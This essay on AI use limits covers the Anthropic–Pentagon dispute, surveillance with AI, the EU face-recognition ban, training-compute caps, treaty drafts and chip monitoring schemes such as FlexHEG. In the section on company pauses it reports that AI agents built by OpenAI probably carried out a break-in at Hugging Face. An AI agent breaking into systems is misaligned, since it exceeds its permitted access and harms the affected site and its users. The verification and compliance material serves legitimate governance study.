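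In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

Both companies had a reasonable argument for changing their policies, since a blanket ban on military work also rules out repairing insecure software, and few policies written in 2018 fit the AI of 2025. But neither change required technical work or anyone else's consent, and the people the promises protected had no say in ending them.

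OpenAI has since adopted narrower limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company published principles in July 2026 describing its Pentagon contracts, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. By then, Anthropic had been in court with the Pentagon for four months over two very similar exclusions.

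### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed the department to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The policy excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. While these exclusions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

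In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. More than an hour before the deadline the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any business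 with the company. Both allowed up to six months for the transition.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcements, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Anthropic's exclusions had applied only to people using Claude, so the department could avoid them by changing supplier. About five months had passed since the department's first demand. The remaining technical work was to remove Claude from military systems, and the department allowed 180 days for this. The court's account contains no evidence that anyone had used Claude for either excluded purpose, but Anthropic would have had no direct way of seeing such use.

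The department's case is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the institute's argument that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

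As an example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the exclusions. If he understood them correctly, an officer might have to wait for the company's answer in the middle of an operation.

The government's lawyers added that models are too large and opaque for the department to check as it would a piece of hardware, so it has to trust whoever trained them. One of the lawyers, Eric Hamilton, said at a hearing that the company might go beyond raising objections and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

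Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He excluded lethal autonomous warfare because he said Claude was not reliable enough for it, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He excluded surveillance because he said AI had made possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. The government's secret reading of "relevant" in the call-records case supports this last argument.

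Anthropic also argued that it could not interfere. Once the department has installed a copy of Claude, the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Given that offer, "veto" is a strange word for what Anthropic was asking for, at least if other suppliers are good enough. If only one model can do the job, refusing to supply it for a particular use does begin to resemble a veto. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, which weakens his own complaint. But the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so replacing it was apparently not so easy.

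It is also unclear how far apart the two sides were. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exclusions in the court record. He may have been thinking of the stricter terms for contractors who use the commercial version. If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the department can accept exclusions on the same two subjects, depending perhaps on how they are worded and who interprets them. In a memo to staff that a news site published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

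### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation and the orders of 27 February. She ruled against the government on 27 August. That designation relied on section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that officials had punished it for criticising them in public. By then the government no longer claimed that the company could tamper with a model already in use. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

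Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. An article in the legal publication Lawfare similarly argued that the government does not need extraordinary powers to "break up with a vendor".

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to it and in April refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing the danger of suspending it during a war with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

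FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, secretly add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, even the way Anthropic trains Claude could count as manipulation, since training might constrain military operations without any later interference. The department did not give the advance notice that FASCSA requires, but the majority considered this harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

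The two courts also disagreed about the facts. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin had given little weight to either incident. The refusals involved the CDC's commercial version of Claude, and the statement was a remark by an unnamed executive to a contractor, after which Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, whereas Lin held that it had acted because of what the company said in public.

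The Washington ruling matters to other developers because it covers limits that a company trains into a model. The government may now have grounds to exclude a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks. Training is the one kind of limit that a customer without the model's weights cannot remove simply by negotiating. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without protection. A court could still reject an unreasonable designation, but the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

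Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation and the second stands. But Steptoe points out that by 19 October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the second designation broadly.

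### When Microsoft withdrew its services

Running the computers gave Microsoft more control over how a military customer used its services. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and on 25 September cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using.

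The limit worked about seven weeks after the report appeared. Microsoft could enforce it by closing accounts, without going to court or persuading the customer. Anthropic could not have cut off a copy of Claude on a military network in a similar way. Anthropic was also dealing with its own government, rather than a foreign one as Microsoft was, and that government could order every federal agency and military contractor to stop doing business with it.

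But Microsoft had not discovered the surveillance on its own. It said it had not looked at customers' content, out of respect for their privacy, so it relied on its own business records and on journalists' reporting. The recordings also survived. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A customer that loses a service still has its data and staff, and can look for another supplier.

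### AI and data that agencies already hold

Much of the surveillance that worried Amodei requires no new data collection. Agencies already hold enormous archives, and the rules for them date from a time when people had to read the intercepts or watch the footage. Suppose an archive contains a million hours of recorded calls. An analyst who listens for 1,500 hours a year would need 667 years to hear them all, so nobody hears most of the callers. If software can transcribe and summarise an hour of speech for ten cents (an invented price), it can process the whole archive for $100,000. This removes the protection that Marx attributed to inefficiency, without any change to the recordings or the rules.

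Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* applies this argument to American intelligence. Besides Section 702, agencies rely on Executive Order 12333, under which they can collect communications abroad in bulk without a court's approval. In one programme the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each one for 30 days. Americans' messages end up in these collections too, and language models could weaken three of the rules that protect them:

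- *Retention.* Agencies must delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official states in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence purpose. A model could draft such statements faster than any official could seriously consider them.
- *Masking.* Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request, which leaves a record. A model that has read enough reports may be able to work out the name without any request.
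- *Searching.* Under Section 702, special restrictions apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address. If the analyst instead asks a model who is organising a protest, it can find the person from the meaning of the messages, and nobody has entered a name.

These predictions are based on what the software can do, and Just Security does not cite a case in which an agency has used it in any of these ways. If the surveillance court has considered the problem, its analysis is still classified. Congress could also repair the rules by defining a search by whose messages it returns instead of by the words someone typed, and by requiring agencies to log every prompt. A logged model would be easier to audit than an analyst, who can guess who USP1 is without leaving any trace. An auditor would still struggle to tell whether the model was right, because nobody can check a prediction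 that a particular person would have carried out an attack.

Contract limits like those Anthropic and OpenAI wrote may not help much here. Just Security notes that the government does not regard these programmes as "mass domestic surveillance", because their targets are foreigners. An agency could therefore run a model over millions of Americans' messages and still say it had complied with a ban on domestic surveillance.

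Immigration agencies are already using AI on records that people supplied for other reasons. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes ImmigrationOS, a platform that the enforcement agency ICE uses to combine government records with commercial data and help choose whom to pursue. Another agency runs software over the text of asylum applications to flag some for closer scrutiny. That use is hardly redirection, since the agency's job is to check applications. But the software also monitors the network of lawyers and others who prepare the applications, which applicants are unlikely to expect. The agency extended the software nationwide before approving the legally required privacy assessment, and it does not tell applicants when the software has flagged them.

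ICE also plans to monitor social media around the clock with nearly 30 contractors, and has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. That would be about 267 million posts a day for each contractor, so they will see only the tiny fraction that the software selects. Outsiders have trouble tracking ICE's use of these systems. Records that campaigners obtained through litigation show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

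Mackler expects such tools to be used on citizens too, because a targeting model tested on immigrants would need only different data. This is the second premise of the argument against use limits, and she cites the watchlists created after 2001 as a precedent. She is right that redirecting the software would be easy, but the legal and political difficulty of getting round the rules, *R*, would be greater for citizens than it has been for immigrants, because citizens have stronger legal protection and can vote.

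### The European ban on live face recognition

Face recognition makes it practical to search large amounts of video, as language models do for intercepted messages. When detectives had to watch footage themselves, they rarely had the resources to trace one person through a week of recordings from a whole city. Software can now do this by comparing every face in the footage with a photograph of that person.

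Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which mainly means matching people's faces against a database as they walk past. There are three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

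Even then, a member state must first pass a law that allows such searches. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency the police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

The EU AI Act sets demanding conditions for police searches that use live face recognition, but these conditions do not restrict the equipment. For some other practices, such as social scoring, the Act bans selling the systems as well as using them. For live face recognition it bans only the use, because police need working systems for the exceptions. This ban covers only law enforcement, and the Act as a whole does not apply to national security.

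The ban depends heavily on the meaning of "real-time". The Act counts identification after a short delay as real-time, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few seconds, but it sets no exact time limit. Guidelines from the European Commission treat a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place where they were recorded. After that, the search falls under the milder rules for "post" identification.

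When the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, police will need approval for later searches too, but they will have up to 48 hours after starting a search to request it. They will not need approval for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. The Act requires searches to be connected to a crime, but not necessarily one on its list of serious crimes.

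In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil-liberties groups argued that the police could match the images quickly enough for the EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification to apply. That argument would be much harder to make if the police waited until after a march to identify people, even though people would have just as much reason to stay away.

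There are good reasons to treat live facial recognition searches differently from later ones. A live match can lead to an arrest on the spot, perhaps of the wrong person, while a later search usually starts from a known crime and gives officers time to check the result. But both can use the same cameras, matching software and photographs, so a police force equipped for later searches needs only to connect the software to the live feed to run live ones.

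## Limits on AI training when the data centres remain

A data centre full of AI chips is at least as easy to redirect as a police camera network. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions during the day, which is called *inference*, and to train a more capable model at night. Several proposals for a treaty on advanced AI would forbid the largest training runs but allow inference, so that people keep the services they already use. This would be a use limit that leaves the chips in place as latent capacity. The limit is usually a cap on *compute*, the amount of processing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

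### How long a forbidden run takes

The training time follows from four numbers:

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *v* × *u*)

Here *C* is the training compute, *n* the number of chips, *v* the peak speed of one chip, and *u* the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. The H100, a chip made by Nvidia that many proposals use as a unit, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about seven hours. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete the 10²⁴ run.

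Small changes in the assumptions matter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the last figure at two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed.

Nobody could detect a breach and respond within seven hours, so a cap of 10²⁴ has to be well below the level at which models become dangerous. The time it takes to get from the cap to that level is the time available to respond. Nobody knows what that level is. If it is 10²⁶, the 100,000 chips would take a month to reach it, and if it is 10²⁷, they would take more than nine months.

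The formula leaves out most of what makes training hard. Somebody has to collect and clean the data, and a skilled team has to run the job. The network has to be fast enough for all the chips to work on one model, which inference doesn't require. Runs also fail when hardware breaks or the training goes wrong, and engineers have to go back to an earlier version of the model. Afterwards the model usually needs more training before it is useful.

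All of this slows breakout, but a government that planned to break the treaty could do much of it beforehand by gathering data openly and rehearsing on small runs that the treaty allowed. The 29 days roughly cover the work that it could not start without breaking the cap.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, because researchers find better training methods and better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that it falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Estimates differ partly because researchers measure the fall differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for models that match an older model's ability with less compute, while other researchers retrain small models with one improvement removed at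 a time.

If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year and the chips stay the same, a breakout that takes 29 days today will take 29 / *g*ᵗ days after *t* years. The last column of the table shows when a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁴:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Breakout time after one year | After two years | Years until the model fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
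| 2 times | 14 days | 7 days | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 10 days | 3 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 5 days | 19 hours | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 12 hours | 12 minutes | 1.1 |

After that date, the treaty permits the training run, so nobody needs to violate it to carry out the run. The treaty's members could lower the compute cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

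The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since few technologies improve 3,600-fold in two years. Even the middle rows may exaggerate the danger from small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model and measured how much extra compute it needed. At small scale, their experiments explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known improvements added less than another tenfold.

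Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps more as compute grows. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.5 times in the earlier estimate.

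This is reassuring about someone with sixteen chips in a basement, but less so about a state with a large data centre, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is large enough to benefit from much of what small runs miss. The largest models in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the study covers only the first stage of training. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

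The number of chips can also grow during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops and the follower cheats from the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader and now has less and less to copy. But if both countries observe the pause while their compute doubles every six months, the gap in ability stays the same and the follower can close it faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

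As the time for a response shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. He calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on payoffs he made up. They also assume that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the frozen leader. In the same model, a leader that paused for three years while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first. The basic mechanism holds despite these doubts, but it isn't inevitable, because a treaty can limit how many new chips anyone makes.

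### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues have written out such a treaty in full. They work, as Barnett does, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and they want governments to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their draft puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, and divides training runs by size:

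| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site beforehand |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The top limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit there partly to allow for better algorithms and partly because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

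Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely. Each country would update its list of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

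Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can find a site with 10,000 chips from its size and power consumption, but they are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. A monitoring threshold of 16 chips is therefore ambitious. It may also be too high to enforce the limit on retraining old models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Developers have published the weights of many of these older models.

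In the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras and power readings, and would rerun some of the jobs that operators reported. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the underlying idea as accounting, in which the operator shows what its chips did until too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run.

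By the formula, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100,000 chips seven hours, or 0.08 per cent of a year, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of its chips' time. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of checking difficult against a determined state. They are more hopeful about slow network links between groups of chips, which would be fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow for training across the whole building.

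The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which amounts to holding *g* close to 1. Governments would interview people who used to do such research and track where they work. This is feasible if few people can do the research, and Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. But developing a new idea takes much less equipment than a large training run, and a ban aimed at people would do little to stop AI systems that could do the research themselves.

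The draft treaty limits what members may do with their chips. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them. Ordinary withdrawal clauses contain no similar requirement, and Scher and colleagues say they found no close precedent.

A government that leaves the agreement because it thinks its survival is at stake has strong reason to keep its chips. North Korea did not surrender its fuel rods when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft allows other members to sabotage, seize or bomb the chips if sanctions fail. As Scher and colleagues point out, gathering chips at known sites makes this easier. It also gives a government that fears an attack a reason to hide some of them, as Iran has come to do with its uranium.

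### How a training cap would end

Since the treaties in his survey did not define success, Finke tried to work out how a cap on training should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some less advanced states have not, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. The members would raise the cap in steps as the risks came under control, and the hard part is defining when they are.

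He compares several tests for lifting the cap. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence about the models that the cap has kept anyone from building, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments might not accept its verdict. Companies with money at stake would work hard to pass a technical test whether or not their models were safe.

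Finke therefore proposes to put off the choice. The cap would apply from the first day and run for five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would then have to agree to the conditions, and if they could not, they might extend the cap by two years or end it. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on what to do. Unlike his proposal, the convention imposed no binding cuts in the meantime.

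The cap is most vulnerable in its fifth year, when members vote on whether to extend it. If an extension requires agreement, one large country that wants to resume training can block it. Algorithms may also improve before then. If they cut the compute needed threefold each year, the 29-day run would take about three hours by the time of the vote, leaving members very little time to react if the talks failed.

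Finke would let a member leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members must be able to leave the agreement before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. About a quarter of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

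Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal because he is worried about an outsider, and a short period protects the members against it. Scher and colleagues want twelve months to protect everyone else from a member that leaves. One clause can't serve both purposes well. If a country kept its 100,000 chips and observed the cap during Finke's notice period, the others would have about five months' warning of a 10²⁶ run. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, they would have a year, and the country would then have to start again without chips, provided it had really given them up. Finke says he would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could realistically catch up.

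### Pauses and pledges by companies

Companies that pause some of their own training can restart it within weeks. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI probably carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

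In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI kept its chips, code and staff ready throughout the August pause, so it could restart at any time. This was an easy case because the company always meant to resume, and some of the chips may have been doing other work in the meantime. Restarting after a five-year pause would be harder, because many of the engineers would have left and the software would no longer fit the newest chips.

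Nobody outside OpenAI could make it pause or keep it from restarting. A company can bind itself a little more firmly by promising in advance to stop under stated conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was building. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

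A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may end up with the same models from less careful developers. The same is true of countries. Scher and colleagues, who want everyone to stop, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan's follower takes longer but still overtakes a leader that waits more than a year.

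Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years before the company rewrote it. The new policy does not require a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

### Removing the chips

A treaty could avoid much of this by getting rid of the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. Others would almost certainly notice the attempt, because advanced chips are so hard to make and depend on so few suppliers. This would be much safer than a breakout time of 29 days, and inspectors would no longer have to work out what each chip was doing.

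They rejected the idea because people would lose services that run on the same chips: translation, programming tools, medical software and chemistry research. Nearly all of these could continue under the draft. In the test for dismantling a system, the value of the permitted uses, *V*, is far larger here than it was for Britain's identity register, and it grows every year as more firms depend on the services. Scher and colleagues think monitoring can work well enough that the extra breakout time does not clearly justify losing these services.

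The objection has force even for people who are very worried about AI, since few countries would sign a treaty that took away everyone's software. But it holds only if monitoring works. If monitoring fails, the draft requires operators to switch their chips off, and Barnett notes that this ends the economic benefits just as surely. That seems to combine the drawbacks of both arrangements, because the chips would be useless to their owners but still available for a breakout.

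How much *V* matters depends on the expected harm it is weighed against. Someone who agrees with Scher and colleagues that advanced AI could end human life will accept very large losses to slow a breakout, while someone who expects it to be useful and mostly manageable will not give up a working hospital system for that. Calculations of breakout time can't settle this disagreement.

Governments could also remove only part of the capacity, either by stopping production of new chips or by keeping the chips and removing the fast connections that large training runs need. Either step lowers the latent capacity and leaves most of *V* intact. The draft allows for limits on chip production for this reason.

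### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A model trained right up to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has used only 1 per cent of the computation needed for a run of 10²⁶, so a country that continued from there would save almost nothing. Ordinary reactor fuel, by contrast, has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The latent capacity in AI is in the chips, except in the case of models that already exceed the cap. The draft has a separate limit on retraining because of these models, of which there were between 50 and 100 in mid-2025.

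Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI model, and the amount keeps falling. The purity of fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon, by contrast, is set by physics and is about the same now as in 1945, so a bomb-maker knows what to aim for.

The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. A kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it or ship it abroad. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap drive. Barnett argues that a government known to have trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have to look for very small clusters.

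If someone steals a model's weights, the thief's breakout time is close to zero. If a country breaks the training cap but then gives in to pressure, the others can't restore the old situation as they could by removing uranium, so they have to stop the training run before it finishes. A response that comes a week late may achieve very little once the model is finished, whereas it may still be useful against a state that has enriched uranium but not yet built a bomb.

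AI chips wear out and become obsolete, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Scher and colleagues say a chip is typically in use for only a few years, so they are less concerned about sales of chips than about sales of the machines that make them. If chip production stopped, the latent capacity for AI training would shrink on its own.

That would help less than it seems to. If a fifth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a third would be left after five years, and a run that takes 29 days today would take 88. But this assumes that algorithms don't improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by more than a factor of 1.25 a year, breakout would get faster even as the chips failed. Every estimate above is higher than that, including the ceiling of about 1.5 that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply for small-scale training.

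## Monitoring systems built to enforce limits on AI

Inspectors need registers, sensors and reports to stop a forbidden training run. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give them a list of almost every large AI cluster in the world. All four premises of the argument against use limits also apply to this infrastructure. The registers and sensors would probably outlast the officials who set them up, and putting them to a new use would cost much less than building them did. A government could rewrite the rules on access faster than anyone could remove the equipment from the data centres. Many people would also have a motive to redirect the system, including outsiders like the intruders who took over the wiretap functions at Vodafone Greece.

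### What each tool reveals

Most proposals combine several tools, which differ a great deal in what they would give a later user:

| Tool | What it reveals | What a later user could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns advanced chips, and where | Choose sites to seize, sabotage or bomb |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Watch or cut off particular customers |
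| Chip location reports | Roughly where each chip is | Follow a company's equipment |
| On-site inspection | What is in the building and, sometimes, what the chips are doing | Steal trade or military secrets |
| Chips that accept only approved workloads | What the owner wants to run | Block any work the approver dislikes |

Customer checks are the closest to ordinary surveillance because they keep records on people and companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Chinese companies often rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of buying them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill that would let the department regulate these rentals too.

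A location report can reveal much less. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method usually shows only which country a chip is in. It also depends on a key inside the chip staying secret, because a smuggler who extracted the key could reply from another machine near the landmark.

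Inspections work best when the owner has no time to prepare. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, sensibly complains that American legislators want "periodic" inspections of exported chips without requiring them to be random. But an inspector who arrives unannounced will also see legitimate secrets that the owner would otherwise have put away.

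### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function built into a chip or server that reports or restricts how it is used. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed an ambitious one, known as FlexHEG. They wanted rival states to be able to check each other's AI work without revealing secrets or having to find an inspector whom both sides trust. Suppose a country wants to prove that it trained a model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP:

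1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt data and sign them with a secret key.
3. During training, the guarantee processor counts the AI chip's operations. It attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it.
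4. The next device adds its own count, so that thousands of devices together produce one total.
5. The guarantee processors reduce the total to the statement "less than 10²⁴ FLOP", and the country gives foreign inspectors only that.
6. To prove that it has not trained a larger model on the same chips, the country uses the receipts for all their other work and idle time to do the kind of accounting that Scher and Thiergart described.
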